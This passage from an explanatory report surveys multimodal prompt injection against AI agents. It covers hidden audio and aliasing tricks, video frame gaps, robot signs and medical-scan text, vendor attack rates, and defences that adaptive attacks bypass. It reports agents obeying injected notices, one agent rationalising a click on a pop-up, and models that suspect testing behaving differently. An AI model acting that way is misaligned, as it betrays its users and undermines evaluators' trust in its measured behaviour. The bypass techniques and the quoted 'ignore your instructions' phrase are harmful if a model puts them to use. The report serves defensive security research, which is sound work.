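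An attacker may not need such equipment. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes attacks at slightly lower frequencies that ordinary speakers can reproduce. The paper's own version got commercial models to answer up to 94% of harmful requests, and listeners couldn't distinguish the sound from background noise alone. Those jailbreaks changed the models' answers but didn't make them call tools.

Liu, Li and colleagues also built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks commands that don't seem to come from the main speaker. It cut the ultrasonic attack's average success rate from 82% to 34%, but it raised false alarms on 35% of harmless commands when the background was a recorded office meeting.

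### When software resamples a recording

Reducing the number of samples in a recording can reveal hidden sound, just as shrinking a picture can reveal hidden text. A 2021 survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, suggested applying the image attack to audio. Trail of Bits included audio transformations in its talk on image scaling at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025.

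Suppose a recording has 48,000 samples per second and a speech model expects 16,000. The crudest method is to keep every third sample. The new recording can represent only frequencies up to 8 kHz, but higher ones don't simply disappear. They move to

new frequency = |old frequency − 16 kHz|

Resampling audio to a lower rate can turn a 17 kHz tone, which many adults can't hear, into an easily audible 1 kHz tone. This effect is called aliasing, and an attacker could in principle use it to shift a whole spoken sentence into the audible range. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains the equivalent effect in images and why removing the high frequencies before resampling prevents it.

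Good audio software does this filtering, so resampling often protects a model. In *ALIF* (2024), a study of attacks on speech services, only 39% of a sample of attack recordings still worked after resampling to 12,000 samples per second, and 20% after resampling to 8,000. An attacker would need to find a product that filters poorly. In its talk abstract, Trail of Bits names no product vulnerable to the audio version and gives no success rate.

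### Video

A video model usually processes only some of a video's frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that samples 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, leaving gaps of eight seconds. A four-second violent clip can fall entirely between two sampled frames, so the model never reports violence that a human viewer would see.

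Some models instead select the frames that seem most relevant to the user's question. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters videos so that this selection skips the harmful frames. Re-encoding the video at a lower resolution reduced the attack's success rate by 48 percentage points.

Frame selection can also hinder an attacker. Sampling and averaging frames dilutes faint noise, a problem that *VidDoS* (2026), an attack meant to make video models generate excessive output, had to overcome. A written instruction would reach the model more easily, since text that stayed on screen for eight seconds would appear in at least one selected frame in the two-minute example. None of these three studies tested that, and none involved a tool call.

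### Signs that robots read

A robot that uses a VLM to plan its movements may read any sign in its camera's view. *CHAI* (2025) describes software that searches for effective wording and designs signs that work across many scenes. The signs changed the decisions of models for landing drones, driving and tracking objects, with success rates of up to 93%. They also influenced a real robotic vehicle. A wrong decision about where to land can do physical damage, even though these attacks involved no API call.

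*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists 20 short messages that an attacker could place near a robot arm as it sorts items into baskets. Some resemble ordinary labels, some imitate messages from the robot's control system, and others directly contradict the operator. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers notices on walls and appliances, but the robot software it tested couldn't read text in a scene. The researchers inserted the words into the robot's observations instead, so their experiment tested a text attack.

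An attacker can also do harm by stopping a robot. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites earlier work in which false but plausible warnings kept robots idle or distracted.

Training robots to ignore all signs would make them less useful and sometimes less safe, because some signs contain real warnings. As *CHAI* argues, robots have to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to their surroundings and task.

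### Small text in medical images

A model's false answer can be dangerous even when the model controls no tool or robot. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to describe scans and photographs from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Injected text told the models to report that the organ looked healthy. The attacker needed only a way to alter what the hospital sent the models, not access to their weights.

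| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The study covered 594 attacks. Some put the instruction in the typed prompt or in an earlier image, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of text on the scan. Tiny or faint text was about as effective as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the Claude models, perhaps because they had trouble reading it.

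All four models are old, and they performed poorly even on clean images. The attack changed only a description, and a doctor who examined the scan could still catch the error. The risk would be greater if a hospital used such descriptions to decide which scans a doctor examines first.

### How the risks differ

| Input | Would a person notice? | What the attacker needs | Effect in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
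| Altered audio file | Possibly an echo; not tested on people | Weights of the target or a close relative | Tool calls on local and hosted models |
| Command played aloud | Rarely with ultrasound; other disguises are easier to hear | A speaker near the device | Tool calls in simulation and on one phone |
| Resampled audio | Probably not, if the hidden sound is high enough | Knowledge of the product's resampling method | No published success rate |
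| Video | Often, because viewers see frames that the model misses | Knowledge of how the model picks frames, or its weights | Changed answers and excessive output |
| Printed sign | Yes, though it may look ordinary | A place to put it | Changed decisions, including on a real vehicle |
| Text in a medical scan | Easily missed if tiny or faint | A way to alter the scan | Missed cancers |

Researchers have tested still images far more thoroughly than sound, video or physical scenes, including on recent commercial models and working products. Sound is the next most tested. Unlike an attack through a picture file, an attack through sound doesn't require the user to open or upload anything, because a microphone picks up whatever is playing nearby. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that one sound in a public place could therefore affect strangers' devices. The attacker still has to get a speaker close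 enough at the right moment, whereas a picture on a website can reach any agent that visits, whenever it visits.

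## Attack rates that developers publish for their own models

AI companies attack their own models before releasing them and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Developers can test a product with its safeguards on and off to see how much they help, which outsiders usually can't do. Most published attack success rates for recent models are a few per cent or less. But results for Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the model, the agent's task, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

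### What each company reports

Anthropic gives the most detail. According to VentureBeat, its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. Attacks on a coding agent in a restricted environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Against an agent working through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. When attackers had up to 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

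Anthropic tested the later Opus 4.8 with an adaptive attacker, which VentureBeat reports succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments before safeguards. Anthropic also tested three other kinds of task and ran a one-week bug bounty, in which outside testers tried to break the model live. It disclosed that the coding results were worse than Opus 4.7's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The article describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, which suggests that its safeguards were on. The drop from 31.5% to zero may be due partly to those safeguards rather than to a better model.

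A result of zero also does not mean there is no risk. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. Developers also cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet in such a sample.

OpenAI separates direct injection, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, from indirect injection, in which the malicious text arrives through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026 for three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, Terra and Luna. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find successful attacks. Indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. According to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect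 Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, which means a failure rate of 2.87%.

Robustness scores can make a large change look small. VentureBeat reports scores of 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking and 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the tests were the same, the share of successful attacks rose about eighteen-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

| Model | Test | Success rate | How the injection probably reached the model |
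|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | Text |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | Screenshots |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | Screenshots |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% | Screenshots |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt, adaptive attacker, before safeguards | 31.5% | Page text, screenshots or both |
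| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | Page text, screenshots or both |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, average | 3.77% | Mostly text |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Mostly text |

The last column is inferred from the kind of agent, because these rates don't separate image attacks from text attacks. Both companies now have newer models than the ones listed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

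Google has explained its methods more fully than its results. The Gemini 3 model card discusses prompt injection under mitigations, but VentureBeat found no attack rate for it there, and none from Meta. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker must write an injection without seeing the conversation it will enter, and the injection scores well only if it extracts private details from many different conversations. In one method, an attacking model proposes injections and the target model returns a probability score for each, which is more feedback than an outsider would normally get.

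*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes running adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. According to SecurityBrief, basic defences sharply reduced the success of simple attacks but were less effective against adaptive ones. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of security unless the developer also explains how hard the attacker tried.

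### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. An attacker who can send 100 emails therefore has a good chance of getting at least one past a defence that stops 99% of them.

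Real attempts aren't independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th attempt. In the actual test, it was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. For independent attempts to produce that figure, each would need a 0.77% chance of success.

The most likely explanation is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always worked in 17.8% of cases and never in the rest, the success rate would still be 17.8% after 200 attempts. Opus 4.6's rate rose with more attempts, but less than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

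Automated attackers also repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes two automated tools that wrote text injections for a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions against attacks they hadn't seen. In the worst case, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version.

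The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers partly attributed it to tools that find one trick and keep rewording it. A thousand attempts by such a tool may include only a handful of different attacks, so their failure may be little evidence that the model would resist another kind of attack.

An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. Once an injection works, the attacker can send it to other people who use the same product. If 10,000 agents read a malicious message and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are dependent, the actual number could be far from 100, because one message might work on nearly every agent and another on none.

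### Tests that cover several companies' models

Anthropic has used a prompt-injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan runs on models from many developers. The Decoder reports that attackers in this benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases on Opus 5, 2.6% on Mythos 5, 2.8% on Fable 5 and 5.5% on Opus 4.8.

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end, failing 94.3% of the time.

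Opus 5's earlier 2.0% would have placed it ahead of both Gemini models, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the test. The tracker's change log refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark. Comparing models within one version is still much fairer than comparing them across system cards, and the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large to be explained by small differences in method. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident.

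Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it measures. Gray Swan (2026) acknowledges that it also does private evaluations for AI labs, but says it funds the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection, so that partnership doesn't seem to have biased the result in Nvidia's favor.

The company also runs public contests where people attack models without knowing which ones they are. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the version launched in October has $300,000 in prize money. In one contest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They got a model to break its rules 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super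 VL.

These figures cover jailbreaks as well as prompt injection, because Gray Swan's contests include both. About a quarter of participants (1,179) achieved at least one break, and they averaged 133 each, so an average over all attempts understates what a skilled attacker can do. Even GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% rate would mean about 650 breaks if participants had divided their messages evenly among the 26 models.

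### Why outside researchers report higher rates

OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 implies that 3.7% of attacks succeeded, while Repeat-After-Me got exact tool calls from the same model in 47% of cases. Most of that gap probably comes from the search for better wording, because the attack rarely worked on GPT-5.5 without it. VentureBeat says OpenAI's score comes from a test against known attacks, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 queries per task.

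Such a budget can greatly raise the attack success rate. If attempts were independent, Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts would become 88% within 1,600. They aren't independent, so this isn't a forecast for Opus 5, but it shows that a rate of 2% and a rate near 50% can both be accurate if they allow different numbers of attempts.

The image also enters the conversation by a different route. Chen and colleagues put their documents in the user's message. OpenAI's direct tests cover users who attack the model, and its indirect tests cover material supplied through a tool. Neither definition neatly fits an innocent user who uploads a stranger's receipt to a chat, so low attack rates on both tests might not apply to that case.

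Researchers may also define success differently. Jia and colleagues got Opus 5 to misdescribe altered pictures 75.6% of the time, which is compatible with a 0% success rate for hijacking a browser agent.

Developers and outside researchers also choose their attacks differently. Developers use their tests to improve their models, as Google does with Gemini, so a model may do best against the kinds of attack its developer already knows. Outside researchers look for attacks the developer missed and are more likely to publish if they find one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case involving Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful injections. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded about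 60% to 80% of the time with one targeted attack, though his sample was small and the attack didn't use an image.

The 720 runs in the commissioned test were repeats of 72 scenarios, so they tested a much narrower range of attacks than 720 different ones would have. Rehberger's rate measures how reliably his chosen attack worked, not how often attacks in general succeed.

Another outside benchmark, *FrontierBreach* by the security vendor PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Attacks also hijacked that model in Gray Swan's test, at a rate of 2.5%, so the claim is wrong or out of date.

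Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If suspicion makes a model more careful, its measured attack rate will be too low. Google tries to avoid this problem when testing Chrome's browsing agent. In Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, the agent enters ordinary web addresses and the software secretly redirects it to simulated copies of the sites.

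### The missing rate for images

Developers rarely publish separate rates for injections that arrive as images. A combined rate puts only a loose limit on the rate for images. If a fraction f of the tests used images and the overall success rate was R, then

image success rate ≤ R / f

The attack rate for images reaches its upper limit when every successful attack used an image. GPT-6 Sol's overall rate is 2.87%, so its image rate could be at most about 5.7% if half the tests used images, or about 57% if only 5% did. If none of the tests used images, the overall rate would place no limit on the image rate.

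Results for graphical interfaces are the closest substitute for image-specific attack rates, because a computer-use agent sees even web text as part of a screenshot. Opus 4.6's 17.8% in that setting is therefore more relevant to visual prompt injection than its 0% for coding. But an agent that resists readable instructions on a screen may still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations or to text that appears only when the image is scaled down. Estimating those risks would require the number of image tests, the kinds of image used and the success rate for each kind.

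## Tests of defences that screen images, warn the model or check its actions

Several defences against visual prompt injection cut attack success rates to a few per cent or less in their developers' own tests. In November 2026, the AdaptiveVPI benchmark tested some of them against attacks revised to get past each one, and the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The defences differ widely in how they work and how they fail.

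### Altering the image

An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so changing the picture slightly can stop it from working. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and random noise can mask the attacker's changes. A diffusion purifier adds noise and then uses an image generator to rebuild a clean picture.

Compressing or blurring images works well against an attacker who doesn't expect it. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack that makes models click in the wrong place on a screen. Mild JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model, and from 73% to below 17% on another. Compression also lowered the first model's accuracy on screenshots the attacker hadn't altered, from 84.2% to 79.3%, while the second model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

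An attacker who expects compression can include it in the optimisation. If C is the compression step, the software minimises L(C(x + δ)) instead of L(x + δ), so it searches for a change δ that still works after compression. JPEG's rounding blocks gradients, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes how one team recommended JPEG as a very effective defence for image classifiers and another team then bypassed it completely with this method.

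*DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots. Fairly strong image compression cut the attack's success rate to 2%. Optimising the attack to survive compression raised this to 28.7%, still well below the rate with no defence.

The strength of the compression also matters. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested perturbations built to survive JPEG compression at quality settings from 60 to 95. When the defender used a much harsher setting of 20, the model still answered 66.9% of questions correctly. In another comparison, a diffusion purifier kept accuracy at 85%, while mild compression, fewer colour levels and light noise each kept it at 40% or less. An attack that has to survive a website's resizing and compression will tend to survive a mild defence too.

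Compression may also restore only part of the accuracy lost to an attack. In *PDA* (2026), it raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 51% on one dataset and from 45% to 68% on another, even though the attacker could change each colour value by at most 2/255 of its range.

None of this does much against large written instructions, because a model that can read an ordinary document can usually read the attacker's text too. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, instead asked an image-editing model to remove injected text, and no attack succeeded afterwards. But editing took almost 13 seconds per picture and more than nine minutes per video.

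### Training the encoder or the model

Developers can instead train the vision encoder to ignore small pixel changes. One way is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> ‖f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Here f is the original encoder and f<sub>θ</sub> is the new one. At each step, the software searches for the small change δ that most distorts the encoder's output, then adjusts the encoder to reduce the distortion. The protection applies mainly to changes within the limit ε, and the slow progress on image classifiers suggests it will be incomplete even for those. A robust encoder must still recognise letters, so it will pass instructions written in an image to the language model.

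The language model can learn to disregard injected instructions. Lu and colleagues tested a method that uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the one that obeys the user over the one that obeys the injected text. The success rate of attacks through images fell from 25.1% to 2.3%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 49.6% to 40.7%, perhaps because the training weakened its general ability to follow instructions.

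### Reading the page for suspicious content

A separate program can inspect each screenshot before the agent acts. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, built one that needs no large model. They observed that screenshots with injected content tend to be unusually smooth, and they measured this with

φ = mean(g²) − (mean g)²

where g is how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. This is the variance of g. It is high for a busy web page and low for one dominated by flat areas. Two ordinary pages in their examples scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard treats anything below 4,450 as suspicious.

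It also reads the text in the screenshot twice, once normally and once with the near-white areas inverted so that pale writing stands out. It then uses simple rules to look for wording that prompts an action, such as a password request or an invitation to follow a link.

SnapGuard detected 66% on average in a test on 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack. It detected about 80% of the VPI-Bench attacks and 53% of those from WebInject, but only 13% of one set of perturbed screenshots. It took 1.8 seconds per image. GPT-4o, when prompted to detect malicious images, took 14.5 seconds and detected 55%, but raised no false alarms.

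SnapGuard's false alarm rate was 9% overall and 14% on screenshots, which is a serious problem for an agent that takes many screenshots. If the errors were independent, a harmless task with 20 screenshots would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small VLMs as guards, using about 177,000 examples of safe and malicious pages. WARD receives the user's request, the screenshot and text from the page's HTML. Attackers can also try to mislead the guard, for example with a fake verdict that the page is safe, so the team trained it on thousands of pages that try this. In a final stage, another model repeatedly rewrote attacks that WARD had caught, and the team trained WARD on the rewrites it missed.

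In the team's tests on VPI-Bench, WARD cut the average rate of completed attacks to zero, from 34% on a computer-use agent and 77% on a browser-use agent. It raised false alarms on about 0.25% of steps in ordinary web tasks, or about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps. Each check took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds but added no delay, because it ran while the agent was deciding what to do.

The team also tried attacks that adapted to WARD. With ten attempts per page, 3% to 6% of cases got through. But the program that wrote these attacks had also been used to train WARD, although this time it worked on new websites. WARD looks for content that a person could read or interpret, and its developers warn that it may miss attacks made only of pixel changes.

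### Warnings and worked examples

Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no effort, but its effect depends on the wording and, as the Repeat-After-Me tests showed, on the model. On the older model that Lu and colleagues used, a general warning about injection reduced attacks through images from 25.1% to 10.7%, but an instruction to ignore any commands in the image raised them to 31.5%. The researchers suspect that this instruction drew the model's attention to the injected text.

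Yang, Ci and Shou (*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, 2025) found that examples work better than warnings. They put a few screenshots into the agent's prompt, some with deceptive content and some without, each followed by a sample answer. Each answer lists anything risky or distracting on the page before choosing an action.

With GPT-4o, pop-ups succeeded 58.3% of the time without a defence, 53.8% with an instruction to ignore them and 5.1% with the examples. In a further test, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time when the agent considered risks first and 5.7% when it planned its action first. In one failure where the agent planned first, it had already decided to click the pop-up and then argued that doing so suited the task.

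The defence didn't stop agents from doing ordinary work. Task success rose from 40.3% to 45.8% in one test without attacks and fell from 87.7% to 84.8% in another. However, the examples make the prompt longer, and agents sometimes reply in the wrong format. Examples that looked different from the test's pop-ups still cut attacks to 6.4%. But both sets of examples showed pop-ups, so the test doesn't show how well the defence handles a different kind of trick.

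### Steering the model from inside

ARGUS, the defence that Lu and colleagues proposed, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers recorded that activity when a VLM was following the user and when it was following an injected instruction. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly in most layers. It computes a score

w · a + b

where a is a list of numbers describing the activity in one layer, and w and b come from training. A positive score means the model appears to be following the attacker. ARGUS can push the score down by replacing a with

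a′ = a − αw, where α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

If the score is already below −τ, α is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the new score is exactly −τ, a level typical of a model following its user. The first token gets a fixed, stronger push. Pushing too hard makes the model worse at the user's task, so the team also searched for directions that do less damage.

ARGUS first checks whether the input seems to contain an injection, and steers the model only if it does. After steering, a final check replaces the reply with a refusal if the model still appears to be following the attacker's instructions.

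The defence cut the success rate of image attacks from 25.1% to 0.1%, or to 4.3% without its final check. It added about 3 milliseconds of computing time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Results for video and sound were similar.

Every attack in the test was an instruction to print random strings, and none involved a tool call. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it. Lu and colleagues assumed that the attacker lacks this access. They didn't test attacks by someone with the weights of an open model, who could compute an image that misleads the classifier and the model together.

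### Checking each action against the task

Harmful actions may be easier to recognise than harmful images. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, which checks whether each action serves the user's request before the runtime carries it out. A quick check approves obvious steps, such as opening the email program when the user wants to send an email. For anything less clear, a model looks for injected instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do and predicts the consequences. If the model rejects the action, it gives a reason and the agent tries again.

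| Agent | Attack success without DeAction | Attack success with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed without it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% | 4% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% | 39.0% | 39.6% |

The agents also finished more of their users' tasks while under attack. Claude's completion rate rose from 44% to 76%, because the feedback let it return to the task instead of stopping.

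DeAction took 7.2 seconds per step on average, a quarter of the total time. On a separate set of 2,264 actions labelled by people, the version of DeAction used in these tests caught 86% of the bad ones, but about 27% of the actions it flagged were fine. Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions could fool it and that it sometimes wrongly predicted the effect of a click at given coordinates.

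Checking actions can't help much when the attacker wants something that fits the request, as with WebMirage's guitars.

### AdaptiveVPI: notices that look harmless

Zhang and colleagues built AdaptiveVPI around a similar weakness. Its pop-ups look like routine notices, such as requests to sign in again or prove you are human. The button leads to a fake sign-in page, a page that asks for permissions, or a harmless file standing in for malware. The button's destination is in the page's HTML but not in the screenshot.

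Six notices, three destinations and ten websites make 180 pages for each of two agents, one computer-use and one browser-use, or 360 in total. The benchmark records how far each attack gets:

1. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page.
2. Engagement means it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
3. Compromise means it types something into the sign-in page, grants the permission or requests the file.

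Direct downloads have no attacker's page, so they count only towards compromise. An interaction counts only if it happens before the defence raises an alarm. On the fixed pages with SnapGuard running, for example, the computer-use agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the relevant runs but never interacted with it, because SnapGuard raised an alarm first.

The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights. For up to ten rounds, a language model revised the notice's wording and the background based on how the defence and agent responded. It couldn't change the user's task or the button's destination. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times, so the rates below don't just reflect one lucky attempt.

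| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages | Browser-use, adapted pages | Computer-use, fixed pages | Computer-use, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not reported | 92.0% | Not reported |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
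| Three written warnings | 89–94% | 95–97% | 97–99% | 99% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81% | 91.99% | 78% | 91.87% |

The averages cover 11 defence configurations for the browser-use agent and 10 for the computer-use agent. ARGUS wasn't among them.

Adapting the attack explains only part of the defences' failure. Attacks using the fixed pages already succeeded about 80% of the time, because most of the defences barely reacted to a polite notice. Adaptation mattered most for SnapGuard, whose alarms on the fixed pages came almost entirely from its smoothness check. For the other defences, some of the increase in success may have come from ten rounds of revision making the notice more persuasive to the agent, rather than from evading the defence.

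Stronger systems may do better than these results suggest. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and around nine in ten notices succeeded against it with no defence. Zhang and colleagues also used that model as the judge in DeAction, whereas Ning and colleagues had used GPT-5.1 and reported that a weaker model made the detailed analysis noticeably worse. The fake sign-in also counted as a compromise once the agent typed anything, even if it was not a real password.

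The attacker didn't need the victim's exact model. Adapted pages that had worked on Qwen also worked, unchanged, on two other open-weight models 84% to 95% of the time on average.

Retraining a detector on the new attacks can stop them but cause many more false alarms. When the researchers trained WARD on their pages, compromises fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% for the computer-use agent and 77% for the browser-use agent. A real sign-in notice and a fake one can look the same, and the useful difference is where the button leads. WARD's developers say it keeps the text and tag names from a page's HTML, so it may not receive the link's address.

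Without retraining, DeAction also raised false alarms, in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on harmless pages, half of which had an ordinary cookie banner. It raised alarms in only 5 of 60 computer-use runs, and the detectors raised none.

### Why a fixed test overstates protection

A fixed test measures how often a defence D fails against an attack a<sub>0</sub> that someone wrote in advance. A real attacker can choose from a large set of possible attacks A, and

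P(a<sub>0</sub> succeeds against D) ≤ max<sub>a ∈ A</sub> P(a succeeds against D)

whenever a<sub>0</sub> is in that set. The gap can be large, especially if the developers tuned the defence on attacks like a<sub>0</sub>. A detector that has learned to recognise "ignore your instructions" may score perfectly on a test full of such phrases and miss a request that avoids them.

Defences against text attacks had already failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. For each defence, they used whichever method seemed most promising: gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

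Two of those defences rely on the prompt. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as prerequisites for the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help.

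Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence that fails after a day's work on rented processors isn't secure in the way encryption is, even if few attackers would make the effort.

### What filters are still good for

A filter can be useful even if the best researchers can get past it, because many attackers will use simpler methods. Most of the injections that Google found on real websites were simple. When Zhang and colleagues tested VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which openly state what the attacker wants, the browser-use agent tried to obey in 98.8% of runs without a defence and in none with WARD, SnapGuard or DeAction.

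Filters can also make an attack more expensive, but how much this helps depends on how many people the attacker can target. Suppose it costs S to develop an attack that gets past the filter and c to put it in front of each agent, and it works with probability p. If n agents see it, the average cost per victim is

(S + nc) / (np)

With S at $100, c at one cent and p at 0.8, each victim costs the attacker about $12.50 if 10 agents see the attack and 2.5 cents if 10,000 do. Raising the development cost, S, therefore discourages attacks on a few people much more than attacks on popular products. The harmless-looking notices are an even harder case, because most of the filters let them through before the attacker had spent anything on adapting them.

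The table shows where each kind of defence is likely to help. The entries for text revealed by shrinking an image are inferences, because none of these tests used such text.

| Defence | Computed pixel changes | Written commands | Text revealed by shrinking | Misleading notices and product pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, blur or noise | Often, but less if the attacker prepares for it | Only if the writing becomes hard to read | Possibly, if applied before shrinking | Little, unless pixel changes do the misleading |
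| Robust encoder | Partly, for small changes | No | No | Only against small pixel changes |
| Training the model to obey the user | Uncertain | Yes, with some loss of accuracy | Probably, as for other written commands | Little, if there is no command to reject |
| Detectors such as SnapGuard and WARD | Unreliable | Yes, if the command is explicit | Only if they inspect the smaller copy | Weak, or prone to false alarms |
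| Warnings | Uncertain | Varies by model | Varies by model | Little |
| Worked examples | Uncertain | Yes, for attacks like those shown | Possibly | Some, if they resemble the examples |
| Steering | Not tested | Yes, in one narrow test | Probably, as for other written commands | Not tested |
| Action checks | Yes, if the action is clearly off-task | Yes, if the action is clearly off-task | Yes, if the action is clearly off-task | Weak when the action seems to fit the task |

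## Limits on what an agent may do: formal guarantees and user approval

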